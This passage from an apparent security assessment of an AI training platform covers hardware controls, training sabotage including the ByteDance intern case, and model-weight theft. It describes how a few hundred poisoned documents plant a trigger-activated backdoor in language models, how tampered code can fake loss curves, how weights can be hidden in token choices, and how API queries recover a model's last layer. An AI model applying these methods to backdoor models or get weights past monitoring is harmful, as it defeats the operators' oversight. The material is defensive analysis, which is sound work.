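Both measures can also delay security fixes. Conference Intel notes that some projects had pinned old versions of PyTorch, which left their users exposed to the TorchScript flaw long after a fix was available. The operator of the invented platform could run an internal copy of PyPI that holds back new releases for three days, and make a named person responsible for approving exceptions for security fixes. Tenants would then get the delay by default.

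If a malicious version is installed, uninstalling it isn't enough. Datadog advises treating every credential on the machine as exposed. On the invented platform, that includes any credentials the tenant's jobs use to reach storage or outside services.

### Management controllers

Most servers contain a second, much smaller computer called a baseboard management controller (BMC). It has its own processor, firmware and usually a network connection, and it lets administrators restart or reinstall the server even when the operating system has crashed.

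An attacker who controls the BMC can do the same without an account on the operating system. Reinstalling the operating system won't remove an attacker who has altered the BMC's firmware, because the firmware is stored elsewhere. An attacker who switched off all 128 servers of the invented platform for a day would waste $49,152 of accelerator time, not counting lost work.

Attackers have exploited such flaws. In June 2025, CISA added CVE-2024-54085 to its list of exploited flaws. This flaw lets an attacker bypass the login on BMCs that run AMI's MegaRAC firmware, which several server makers use. The listing means CISA had evidence of exploitation, but it doesn't show how common the attacks were or whether any hit AI platforms.

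Operators should put BMCs on the separate management network. However, many BMCs also accept commands from the server they manage, so a tenant who escapes from a container might reach the BMC without using that network. The assessor should try to reach the BMC from inside a server as well as from the tenants' network.

ETSI's 2026 specification suggests using the BMC to return a server to a known state after an attack. This makes sense when the attacker has reached only the operating system. If the BMC is compromised, the operator can't trust it with the recovery and needs another method, such as rewriting its firmware with external equipment or replacing the board.

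### Firmware and startup checks

Secure boot checks a server's software as the server starts. A component that is hard to alter checks the digital signature on the first piece of firmware, which checks the next piece, and so on up to the operating system. If a signature is wrong, the server stops booting.

Measured boot records which software starts during boot but doesn't block any of it. Each stage calculates a checksum of the next and stores it in protected hardware. The operator can then request a signed report of these checksums, a process called attestation, and compare them with the expected values. This helps detect software that has a valid signature but shouldn't be there, such as an old version with a known flaw.

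ETSI requires secure boot but mentions attestation only as an example of what some solutions can do. It also describes separate protected hardware for the server and for each accelerator. The assessor should ask about both the server and its accelerators, since the server may pass its own checks while an accelerator runs altered firmware.

A Chinese standard covers the accelerators themselves. The Cyber Security Association of China (CSAC) issued the *Technical Specification for Security of Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Chips in Data Centers* (T/CSAC 024-2025) in November 2025, and it took effect on 28 May 2026. It has 11 mandatory requirements and 8 recommendations, each with a test method. It is an association standard, not a national standard like *GB/T 45958-2025*. Huawei, Cambricon and Alibaba Cloud helped draft it.

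| Subject | Mandatory | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A unique identifier for each chip | An identity certificate based on protected hardware |
| Ports and interfaces | A way to close debugging interfaces; authentication on debugging and serial ports; no way around the protection of the chip's memory | – |
| Firmware | No high-severity flaw that has been public for more than six months; backup and recovery; checks on every upgrade; no return to older versions | Checks at every start; protection against changes while the chip runs |
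| Keys and data | Protected storage for keys; cryptography that meets a basic Chinese standard | A built-in root key; encryption of models and datasets; protected memory for data in use |
| Faults | Detection of power loss, broken links and damaged firmware | – |
| Laboratory attacks | – | Resistance to side-channel attacks and to faults that an attacker causes during startup |

A chip that meets only the mandatory firmware requirements could start with altered firmware. It must check an upgrade before installing it, but checking the firmware at every start and preventing programs from changing it after installation are only recommended. The chip must also be able to recover from damage, but the example test is a power cut during an upgrade, which wouldn't reveal malicious firmware that works normally. Buyers should ask for both recommended protections in the contract.

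Six months is also a long time to leave a serious flaw unfixed. The operator should ask the chip maker how quickly it usually releases fixes, and set a shorter deadline for installing them.

### Ports and the system clock

Someone with physical access to a server may be able to bypass its software protections through a debugging port such as JTAG. ETSI requires such external ports to be disabled after manufacture. CSAC requires only that the chip have a way to disable them, so a chip that meets CSAC's standard can still arrive with a port enabled. Locked racks, cameras and a record of who opened which rack also help, particularly against technicians, who have a legitimate reason to be near the servers.

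Several protections depend on the clock. If an attacker sets it back, expired certificates may become valid again. Setting it forward makes valid credentials expire, and jobs may crash, as one of Reflection's did. A fast clock can also defeat a package cooldown. If the cooldown is three days and the clock is four days fast, the install tool would accept a package uploaded an hour ago. Wrong times in the logs also make it hard to reconstruct the order of events after an attack.

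Only a few administrators should be able to change a server's clock, and servers should get the time from several sources they can authenticate. The operator can also compare all 128 clocks every few minutes and investigate any that differ by more than a second or so.

### The model bill of materials

A bill of materials is a list of everything that went into a product. For software, it lists the libraries and their versions, so an operator with good records could have taken only minutes to find every image that contained LiteLLM 1.82.7. ETSI recommends that platforms also offer bills of materials for models, covering the training and testing data, any pretrained model the developer started from, the model's structure, and properties such as accuracy.

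To use the service, a tenant sends this information to the platform, which calculates a checksum or digital signature and returns it in a "proof manifest". Anyone who can verify the manifest can later check whether the information has changed. On the invented platform, tenant B could record which open-weight model each of its fine-tuned models came from. If a publisher later withdrew one of the open-weight models because of tampering, B would know which of its own models to replace.

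But the signature proves only that the record hasn't changed since the platform signed it. If B listed the wrong dataset, by mistake or on purpose, the platform would still sign the false entry. ETSI also leaves the format of the manifest open, so one platform's software may not be able to read another platform's manifest.

Annex E of the specification warns that attackers can use a bill of materials to look for weak points and prepare an attack with less effort, for example by looking up known flaws in the model the developer started from. They may also alter the bill of materials to mislead people who rely on it. ETSI recommends including only what the situation requires, separating public entries from private ones, and strictly controlling access to the private ones. B might publish the name of the original model and its test results but keep the details of its own data private.

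### Checking a new model file

Suppose that tenant D wants to serve an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 140 gigabytes. D can check them like this:

1. Record the publisher and the exact version, using a fixed identifier instead of a label such as "latest", which the publisher can move to another file. Then compare the file's checksum with the publisher's, preferably from a different site. This reveals changes made after publication, but it offers no protection from a malicious publisher.
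2. Accept the model in safetensors format if possible. If it comes with its own Python code, someone at D has to read that code first.
3. If only a pickle file is available, convert it to safetensors on a separate machine with no credentials and no network connection. The machine should have PyTorch 2.10.0 or later, with `weights_only` on. Afterwards, move only the converted file to the platform and erase the machine.
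4. Run a fixed set of test prompts and compare the answers with the publisher's results. This will catch a damaged file or the wrong model. It probably won't catch a hidden behaviour that only a particular phrase triggers.
5. Store the file where D's inference servers can read it but not change it, and record the checksum of this final version. The servers should compare it before every load, as ETSI recommends.

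The test prompts would need one server for perhaps two hours, which costs $32. The rest is mostly staff time.

### Checking a new server

Now suppose that one of the 128 servers fails and a replacement arrives. The operator keeps it off the main network until it has passed these checks:

1. Compare the serial numbers of the server, disks, network cards and accelerators with the order, and look for parts that nobody ordered. Record each accelerator's unique identifier.
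2. Change the BMC's password and confirm that tenants can't reach the BMC, either over the network or from inside the server.
3. Install current firmware from the makers on every component, including the BMC and the accelerators, after checking the signatures. Then try to install an older version on one accelerator, which should refuse it.
4. Try to start the server from an unsigned test image. If it starts, secure boot isn't working. If the server supports measured boot, compare its values with those of an identical server that has already passed.
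5. Check that the debugging ports are closed and that the clock agrees with the other servers.
6. Install the operator's standard operating system, drivers and container toolkit, and compare their versions with current security advisories.

If this takes a full day, it costs $384 in accelerator time. The operator will be under the most pressure to skip steps when tenant A's training job has stopped because it is one server short, so the operator should check the spare servers when they arrive.

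## Tampering with training jobs

Someone can tamper with a training job while it runs, even on a server that passed every check on arrival. The tampering may ruin the model, waste computing time or plant a hidden behaviour that nobody notices until after release.

Developers mostly monitor a training job through its loss, a number that measures how far the model's predictions are from the training data. In a healthy job, the loss curve, which plots this number over time, falls quickly at first and then more slowly. The loss is a poor way to detect sabotage because several kinds of tampering barely affect it.

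| What someone changes | Access needed | Effect on the model | Does the loss curve show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code or settings | Write access to the code, the container image or a running server | It learns badly, slowly or not at all | Large changes only, and altered code can report a false loss |
| Data in storage | Write access to any copy the job will read | General damage or a hidden behaviour | General damage usually, a hidden behaviour hardly ever |
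| Messages between accelerators | Control of a server, the communication library or the network | Training stalls or drifts | Stalls and large changes only |
| Checkpoints | Write access to the checkpoint folder | Training continues from an altered or older model | A large change, at the next restart |
| Evaluation results | Write access to the test data, the test program or the results | None, but people misjudge the model | No |

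### What each change does

In its simplest form, a training step updates the parameters $\theta$ like this:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\, g$$

Here *g* is the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. If someone changes the minus sign to a plus, every step makes the model worse and the loss soon climbs. If they instead lower the learning rate by a fifth, the loss still falls, but a little more slowly, and the developers may blame their own choice of settings. The same program also calculates the loss and sends it to the dashboard, so someone who controls the code can make the loss curve look however they like.

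On many platforms, stored training data is easier to reach than code because several people and programs need access to the folder that holds it. Shuffling the captions of a million images would keep the loss higher than it should be, but adding a few hundred documents that teach the model to respond to a secret phrase would not. ETSI's entry on tampered training data covers both kinds of harm.

Messages between accelerators are harder for an attacker to alter usefully. Suppose tenant A trains 12 copies of its model side by side on different data, with each copy split across 64 accelerators. After each step, the job averages the 12 copies' gradients. If an attacker makes one copy send the exact opposite of its gradient, and the 12 gradients are otherwise similar, the average shrinks to (11 − 1)/12, or 83% of its proper size, and training continues slightly more slowly. To reverse the average's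 direction, the altered copy has to send an opposite gradient more than 11 times the normal size. Gradient clipping, a common safeguard, would cap the size of the resulting update but not correct its direction. The developers could easily spot the oversized gradient if they recorded the size of each copy's gradient separately, instead of only the average.

Stopping the messages that a job's accelerators send each other takes much less effort than changing them, since one accelerator that stops sending can hold up the whole job. ETSI's 2026 specification requires protection for data that travels to and from the platform but has no specific requirement to detect changes to these messages. The assessor should add that requirement to the list.

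A checkpoint is a convenient target because the attacker can prepare the replacement elsewhere and wait for the job to restart. An attacker who briefly trains a copy of the checkpoint on a hidden behaviour can return a file with almost the same loss as the original, whereas random changes to the parameters would make the loss jump as soon as training resumed. An attacker could also save an older, genuine checkpoint under the latest checkpoint's name, so that the job repeats work it has already done.

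Someone could alter the evaluation results at the end of a training job without changing the model's parameters. They could swap hard test questions for easy ones, edit the scores or point the test program at a different model. The developers might then release a damaged model or abandon a good one. To make this harder, the test program can record the checksum of the model file it loaded, and a second person can repeat a sample of the tests from a separate account.

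### The ByteDance case

The best-known sabotage of AI training happened at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. In October 2024 the company confirmed that an intern had maliciously interfered with model training in its commercialisation technology team, according to TechNode (2024). Lv, in *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*, dates the statement to 19 October.

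Rumours had already spread that the incident affected more than 8,000 GPUs and caused millions of dollars in damage. ByteDance called this exaggerated and said that its online services and other commercial projects were unaffected. The headline of *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (Rogelberg, 2024) still stated as fact that the intern had caused $10 million in damages.

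ByteDance then sued the former intern, Tian Keyu, for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), according to The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024). The company also sought 20,000 yuan for expenses and a public apology. According to TechNode (2024), it alleged that he had tampered with code in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources, and said that the interference affected only a research project.

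According to 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), a Chinese news article, the court of first instance ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract. It rejected ByteDance's claim for 8 million yuan and its demand for an apology. The article also says he forfeited all his wages as an intern. Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals those wages plus some legal costs, so the two amounts may overlap. ByteDance appealed, and the case was still open in October 2026.

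In a podcast that month, Tian admitted to stopping or freezing a colleague's jobs with a program he had asked GPT to write. He said he did this by hand about five times in roughly ten days to protest how the colleague treated others on the team, not to get more computing power for himself.

Former colleagues responded with a much more serious account. 虎嗅网's *双面田柯宇* (2026) summarises their allegations, which include tampering with stored data, training code and communication between machines from March to July 2024. They say some changes kept the monitoring figures looking normal, and that weeks of checkpoints became useless. By their account, the tampering began in a research project on fewer than 100 GPUs and later moved to a video model called Goku, which ran on hundreds. Three people who worked on Goku have put their names to the document. But it is one side's account, and neither Tian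 nor ByteDance had responded to its new claims by mid-October 2026.

ByteDance and Tian both acknowledge the interference, but its length, its methods and the number of machines affected are disputed. The reported award doesn't settle these questions, because it was for breach of contract. ByteDance had a reason to play down the damage in public, and the former colleagues' account covers a longer period and a more important project than the company described.

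An assessor can learn from the case without deciding who is right. Even by Tian's account, one member of a team could stop another member's jobs. Isolation between tenants wouldn't have prevented that, because both worked for the same tenant. The assessor should therefore ask tenants A, B and C whether their developers can stop each other's jobs or change each other's files, and whether anyone would see who had done it.

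The former colleagues' account of the discovery is also useful, if it is accurate. They say that on 30 July someone happened to notice altered PyTorch code in one machine's container, and that the login records showed that only one person other than the machine's owners had logged in. A program that compared installed libraries with the official versions at every start could have found such a change without relying on chance. They also say that Tian had attended the team's meetings about its search for the fault. When sabotage is possible, the tenant should limit the details of the investigation to a few people and store the login records where the team's developers can't edit them.

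### How much write access to data matters

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando, Chapman and colleagues, October 2025) suggests that a few bad documents can do significant harm even in a dataset of trillions of words. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

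In one experiment, researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. They wanted to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the trigger does, so that the model would write gibberish after the phrase and otherwise behave normally.

The attack was unreliable with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data for the 13-billion-parameter model.

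Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and it does little harm beyond making the model useless whenever the trigger appears. The researchers also fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests after a trigger, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. These experiments don't show whether 250 documents in the original training data could plant something as complex as subtly insecure code, what happens above 13 billion parameters, or whether the backdoor would survive all the later training that a commercial model receives.

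Tenant A's model is about 30 times as large as the biggest one in the study. If it trains on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, its dataset has 8 trillion tokens. At four bytes each, that is 32 terabytes, and 420,000 poisoned tokens would take up less than 2 megabytes. It is very uncertain whether the study's result holds at this size. If it does, someone could add enough poisoned tokens with only a few seconds of write access to the folder.

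An attacker inside the platform also has an advantage over someone who posts poisoned pages on the public web and hopes a developer will collect them. Tenant A filters web pages and removes duplicates before training, which may remove many of the poisoned pages. An attacker who can write to the finished dataset avoids both steps. The copy of token numbers next to the accelerators is therefore the most important one to protect, although people often think of it as temporary.

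When rating access to a data store, the assessor should give little weight to the share of files an account can change, because an account that can change only one file in a thousand may still be able to change 250 documents. Who can write to the data after filtering matters more. On the invented platform, one account could prepare tenant A's dataset and then lose its write access, and the training job could read the files through another account that can't change them. This takes almost no work and blocks most of the people who could otherwise poison the data.

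### Why sabotage looks like an ordinary failure

Large training jobs fail so often that sabotage can be mistaken for an accident. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), from Meta, reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs, or about one every three hours. Meta traced most of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Reflection more recently reported 103 recoveries in 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs, about 60% more per GPU per day, although the two companies may count differently.

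At Reflection's rate, tenant A's 768 accelerators would suffer about four interruptions per week. Suppose a saboteur adds one more each week. If failures occur independently, chance alone produces five or more in 37% of weeks when the average is four, so a week with five would not reveal the sabotage. The saboteur could continue for months before the count looked suspicious.

Silent data corruption is even harder to tell from tampering. It happens when hardware returns a wrong result without reporting an error, for example because of a tiny manufacturing defect. Meta attributed six of its 419 interruptions to silent data corruption. In *Gemini* (2023), Google expected it to affect training every week or two. Both figures are incomplete because nobody can count the errors that went unnoticed.

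In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei, Lausen and colleagues ran the same training on healthy servers and on servers known to silently corrupt data. Most of the individual errors were small, but the models still drifted towards different parameters, and the loss sometimes spiked. An attacker who flips bits in accelerator memory could leave similar traces.

Even when developers know something is wrong, the possible causes are hard to tell apart. According to 凤凰网, when only a few machines in a large job behave abnormally, the cause could be the hardware, the data, the settings or the code. If the fault comes and goes, a successful restart doesn't show that it is fixed.

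The best clue to the cause of errors is whether they follow a machine, a job or a user account. A defective accelerator keeps causing errors when another job uses it, so the operator can take it out of service and see whether the errors stop. If they reappear on healthy machines whenever tenant A's job runs, the cause is probably in the job's code, data or settings, though it may still be an honest bug. If the errors also stop while a particular account is locked, or begin soon after its logins, the operator has a reason to investigate the person who uses it. These checks can take weeks, because random faults may stop for a week by chance.

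### Four ways to detect it

The table compares four methods, using the assumption that tenant A trains 12 copies of its model side by side.

| Method | What it can catch | What it misses | Rough cost for tenant A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed code and data | Changes to files after approval | Bad code or data that someone approved, and changes in memory | $128 per restart, if the check takes five minutes |
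| Hashed checkpoints | Replaced or damaged checkpoints | Tampering before the job wrote the checkpoint | $26 per checkpoint, if training waits a minute |
| Repeated steps on other machines | Hardware faults, and tampering on some of the machines | Poisoned data, and code that is the same everywhere | $184 per day, for one step in 200 |
| Comparison runs | Changes that affect learning in general | Narrow backdoors | $3,072 for 64 accelerators for a day |

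**Signed code and data.** Someone other than the author reviews the training code, settings and list of libraries, then signs their checksums. Before each job starts, the platform compares the installed files with the signed checksums. This check should run from outside the container, because altered code inside it could falsely report a match. It should also compare file contents rather than modification dates, which an intruder can reset.

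A dataset may have a million files, and a single checksum for all of them is inconvenient because the job would have to read all 32 terabytes before it could check any file. A Merkle tree, which ETSI suggests for protecting logs, also works for datasets. It combines the checksums of individual files in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until only one value is left, which the tenant signs. To check one file out of a million, the job needs only about 20 other checksums from the tree, so it can check each file as it loads it.

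**Hashed checkpoints.** The job calculates a checksum when it saves each checkpoint and checks it again before loading. If each of tenant A's 96 servers handles its own share of a 6-terabyte checkpoint at one gigabyte per second, this takes about a minute, and training may be able to continue in the meantime. The checksum must be stored where someone with access to the checkpoint folder can't change it. It should also be signed together with the step number, or an attacker could put back an old checkpoint with its valid checksum.

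**Repeated steps.** Google used repeated calculations to find faulty hardware while training Gemini. Tenant A could do this without spare machines by occasionally pausing, swapping work among its 12 copies and recalculating the same step. If two groups of servers get different results from the same parameters and data, at least one result is wrong.

This check requires the software to give exactly the same result every time, which it often doesn't by default. Computers round numbers after each addition, so adding the same gradients in a different order can change the last digits. Keeping the order fixed takes engineering work and may slow training, and the table omits both. Checking one step in 200 will also usually miss a fault that appears once in a hundred thousand steps.

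**Comparison runs.** Tenant A trains a smaller model twice, first with freshly installed code and a clean copy of the data, then with the files the main job is using. Both runs need the same random starting values and data order, because these also affect the loss. A clear gap between the two loss curves points to a problem with the files. If there is no gap, a backdoor may still be present, because it hardly affects the average loss.

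Tenant A should start with signed files and hashed checkpoints, which take little work and block several of the changes in the first table. Repeated steps are worth the engineering effort if unexplained loss spikes keep appearing. I would rank comparison runs last as a routine measure, but they are useful for investigating once somebody suspects the code.

### Recovering tenant A's job

ETSI's 2026 specification requires a platform that trains models to provide a recovery service. The service must detect problems at the chip, server and network levels, and resume training as soon as the platform has recovered. The 2023 framework only recommended this.

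The older document describes how such a service could work. One monitor watches the accelerators, another the rest of the system, and a third the training software. When any of them detects a problem, the recovery software backs up the job's intermediate data and identifies the cause from the alerts. It then responds, for example by moving the job to other accelerators or restarting the server, and resumes training from the backup.

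ETSI measures recovery in two ways. The recovery point objective is the most work, measured in time, that the tenant is willing to lose. The recovery time objective is how quickly the job should be running again.

Saving the latest state makes sense when a network cable fails, but it is a mistake after tampering, because that state may already contain damage that the service would then restore. It may also be impossible after a sudden crash, because anything held only in a dead accelerator's memory is lost. Tenant A therefore also needs regular checkpoints. If any file has failed its integrity check, the recovery service should stop and ask a person before it resumes.

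For both kinds of failure, the cost in dollars is

$$1{,}536 \times (t_{\text{undetected}} + t_{\text{gap}} + t_{\text{restart}}),$$

where the times are in hours. The first is how long the job ran after the problem began, the second is how old the last good checkpoint was at that point, and the third is how long the job then stood still.

Suppose tenant A saves a checkpoint every two hours and a server crashes just before the next one. The monitor detects the crash almost at once, so A loses two hours of work on 768 accelerators. That is 1,536 accelerator-hours, or $3,072, plus the restart.

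If someone tampers with the job and nobody notices for 72 hours, A loses 55,296 accelerator-hours, or about $110,600. This assumes A still has a clean checkpoint from just before the tampering. If A keeps only the latest few checkpoints, all of them contain the damage, and the job may have to restart from the beginning. Restarting on day 20 would cost $737,280.

Keeping every two-hourly checkpoint for a week would take 84 files and 504 terabytes. Tenant A could instead keep the latest three for crashes and one from every 12 hours for the past week, for a total of 17 checkpoints and about 102 terabytes. The last clean checkpoint might then be up to 12 hours older than the tampering, so the worst-case cost of a 72-hour delay rises to $129,024. The older checkpoints belong in storage where the training job's account can't delete or overwrite them, because a saboteur is most likely to have access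 to that account.

Tenant A also has to find out which saved checkpoint is clean. If the damage produces a testable symptom that persists once it appears, A can test the middle checkpoint first and discard half of the remaining candidates each time. Four tests are enough for the 14 older checkpoints. Without such a symptom, A needs evidence of when the tampering began, such as file records or logins, and should go back to a checkpoint from before the earliest suspicious entry.

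## Leakage of model parameters

Every checkpoint that tenant A keeps for recovery is also a copy of its model that someone could steal. Before training ends, A already has 17 checkpoints in storage, 12 copies of the model in accelerator memory and at least one checkpoint at the outside storage company. A thief needs only one of these copies, of which there are at least 30, to obtain the parameters.

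### Where the copies are

More copies appear once the finished model is in the registry, the store from which applications download it. Inference servers load the file into memory and usually keep it on a local disk so that they can restart quickly. If the server program crashes, the operating system may also write the program's memory to disk for debugging, which creates an unintended copy.

The table matches each place with the closest entries in ETSI's 2023 framework.

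| Where a copy is | Closest ETSI entry | What the entry leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints and registry | Asset entry 1, theft from storage | – |
| Files cached on servers' disks | Asset entry 1, or asset entry 5 (incomplete deletion) once someone deletes them | – |
| Crash files | Asset entry 1 | It mentions only the model file, so a search for model files would miss them |
| Accelerator and ordinary memory | Asset entry 2, theft from memory | – |
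| Network traffic | Platform entry 14, eavesdropping | Traffic between servers inside the platform |
| Backups at another company | None | ETSI's tables cover only assets on the platform |
| Disks that have left a server | Platform entry 10 (stolen disks) and asset entry 5 | Disks that leave with permission, for example for repair |

Some copies are much more useful to a thief than others. Tenant A splits each running copy of its model across 64 accelerators, so a thief who reads one accelerator's memory gets less than 2% of the parameters. The file in the registry is complete, has a standard format and is much smaller than a checkpoint. It needs the strictest access rules, but it is often the copy that the most accounts can read, because every application that uses the model has to download it.

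### Deleted files and discarded disks

Deleting a file usually removes only the reference to it. The data stays on the disk until new data overwrites it, and recovery software can often find it. Overwriting the file doesn't reliably help on a solid-state disk, because the disk's controller writes the new data to a different place and may keep the old data for some time. Storage systems also keep snapshots and earlier versions of files, which remain after the current version is deleted.

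Broken disks are an easily overlooked source of leaks. The operator can't overwrite a disk that no longer responds, but a repair company may be able to read it. If the warranty requires the operator to send broken disks back, those disks may still contain model parameters. Some suppliers let customers keep their broken disks, and the operator should ask for this before buying.

The best protection is to encrypt the parameters before writing them to disk. Once the tenant destroys the key and all its backups, every copy encrypted with that key becomes unreadable, including those on broken disks and in forgotten snapshots. Copies that someone has already decrypted remain readable.

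ETSI recommends that platforms offer an encryption service in which each tenant manages its own keys and can't obtain anyone else's. A tenant should also be able to let a third party decrypt a model, with limits on who may do so and for how long. The service can optionally tie decryption to a particular accelerator, so that a stolen file can't be decrypted on other machines.

An assessor can test deletion by saving a small file containing distinctive text, deleting it in the usual way, and asking an administrator to look for it in the snapshots, old versions and backups.

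### Copying by someone with access

Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, committed the best-documented theft of AI secrets by an employee. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. Meanwhile, he discussed becoming technology chief of one Chinese company and began founding another. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

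The documents Ding took described Google's AI chips and the systems built from them, the software that coordinates thousands of chips, and a custom network card. They did not include model parameters.

A jury convicted Ding on 29 January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. In August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit China's government, but let the trade-secret convictions stand. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he was sentenced on 1 September to 12 months minus one day in prison and ordered to pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that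 he is appealing. In October, the US sanctioned Chinese entities tied to him, according to Hess (2026) in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

Ding pasted material into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded those (The Hacker News, 2026). A tool that scans for the original files would probably not recognise the PDFs. His lawyers argued that thousands of employees could read the documents. An assessor should count how many people can read tenant A's parameters, because wide access makes theft easier and may make it harder to prove in court that the parameters were secret.

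People with legitimate access have leaked parameters too. In March 2023, someone posted the parameters of Meta's first LLaMA model online, about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024, Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, said that a customer's employee had leaked a compressed version of one of Mistral's models. A developer whose customers run its model on their own machines should therefore list each customer as another possible source of a leak.

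Confirmed cases of an outside intruder stealing a leading model's parameters are much harder to find. This is only slightly reassuring, because victims may not notice a theft, and those who notice have reasons not to disclose it.

### How long a theft over the network takes

Ding's 2,000 pages would come to about 200 megabytes at 100 kilobytes per page, which takes less than three minutes to send at 10 megabits per second. Tenant A's model is about 2,000 times as large, and the operator can use that to slow a thief down. A file of *S* bytes, sent at *r* bits per second, takes

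$$t = \frac{8S}{r}$$

seconds. If the thief rounds each of the 400 billion parameters to one byte, which usually harms a model very little, the file is 400 gigabytes. It takes 53 minutes at 1 gigabit per second, but 3.7 days at 10 megabits per second.

The operator can cap the traffic that leaves the part of the platform holding the parameters. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced preliminary limits of this kind. The cap must apply to all outgoing traffic together, because 100 jobs that are each allowed 10 megabits per second can send a gigabit per second in total. The operator also needs an alarm on the total sent to each destination over several weeks, because a patient thief could stay under the cap and still get the whole file.

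Tenant A's own backups would not fit under such a cap. Copying a 6-terabyte checkpoint to the outside storage company every six hours requires a continuous 2.2 gigabits per second. The operator could give these backups a separate route that carries only encrypted files and leads only to A's account at that company. The rule has to specify the account as well as the company. Ding uploaded files to Google's own cloud service, so a rule that allowed all traffic to that service would not have blocked him.

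Compression makes the cap less effective. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who try to sneak parameters out of a data centre over the network. They can compress a model much more than a company that serves it to users can, because they don't need to run it quickly and can repair some of the damage later.

Promptfoo's *Aggressive Compression Model Theft*, an entry in a vulnerability database, gives the example of Qwen2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter. After further training on 11 billion tokens of public data, the compressed model scored within 1.6% of the original on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The last row of the table shows how the same compression would help a thief who stole tenant A's model.

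| What the thief sends | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full checkpoint | 6 TB | 13 hours | 56 days |
| Parameters at two bytes each | 800 GB | 1.8 hours | 7.4 days |
| Parameters at one byte each | 400 GB | 53 minutes | 3.7 days |
| Parameters at 1.15 bits each | 57.5 GB | 8 minutes | 13 hours |

It is uncertain whether this would work on a model more than 250 times as large, and a single test can miss a lot of damage. The entry also mentions 0.1 bits per parameter for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, but that figure is based on how closely the compressed numbers match the originals, which doesn't show that the model would still work.

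Still, the operator should plan for the compressed size. A cap of 5.3 megabits per second gives the operator a week to notice a theft of the one-byte version, but the 1.15-bit version requires a cap of 0.76 megabits per second. Compression also makes slow covert channels more useful to a thief. The channel between partitions of a GH200 would need 13 years to leak A's parameters at two bytes each, but only about 11 months at 1.15 bits each.

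### Parameters hidden in ordinary answers

An inference server under a strict cap on outgoing data must still send out its answers, and an attacker who controls the server could hide the model's parameters in them. Whenever several next words are about equally likely, the altered server picks one according to the next bits of the stolen file. An accomplice who receives the answer as an ordinary customer can then turn the words back into bits, while other readers notice nothing odd.

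This is very slow for a model of A's size. If each token carries one hidden bit, leaking the 57.5-gigabyte version takes 460 billion tokens. A service that writes 10,000 tokens per second would need almost a year and a half, even if every answer went to the accomplice. If only 1% did, it would need 146 years. A small model would leak much faster, and so would a large one if extreme compression turns out to work.

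Roy Rinberg and colleagues proposed a check against this in 2025. A trusted server recomputes some of the answers and looks for words that the model would have been unlikely to pick with the same random numbers. Rounding can change a word even on an uncompromised server, so the check has to tolerate small differences, and an attacker can hide a little data within them.

### Reconstruction through the public interface

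Someone with an ordinary customer account can try to work out a model's parameters from its answers. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes the first recovery of exact parameters from commercial language models in this way, though only those of the last layer.

Before a language model picks a token, it condenses the text so far into a list of *h* numbers, *g*. The last layer multiplies this list by a large table of parameters, *W*:

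$$z = Wg$$

The result, *z*, contains a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than *h*. LLaMA 65B, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and an *h* of 8,192.

The scores therefore can't vary freely. If *h* were 2, every list of 32,000 scores would be a mixture of the same two lists, so the attacker could build a third answer from the first two. With a real model, the attacker sends thousands of random prompts and looks for the point after which each new answer is just a mixture of earlier ones. The number of answers needed to reach that point is *h*, the model's width.

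The same calculation also recovers *W*, except for an unknown *h* × *h* matrix. Some of this uncertainty is unavoidable because rotating *g* and applying the opposite rotation to *W* would leave every answer unchanged, so no number of queries could distinguish the two versions.

Commercial services don't normally reveal all the scores. But OpenAI's interface returned the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and its logit bias feature let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers raised four tokens at a time into the top five, compared them with a fifth token that stayed there, and corrected for the amount they had added. They repeated this until they had every score.

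| OpenAI model | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

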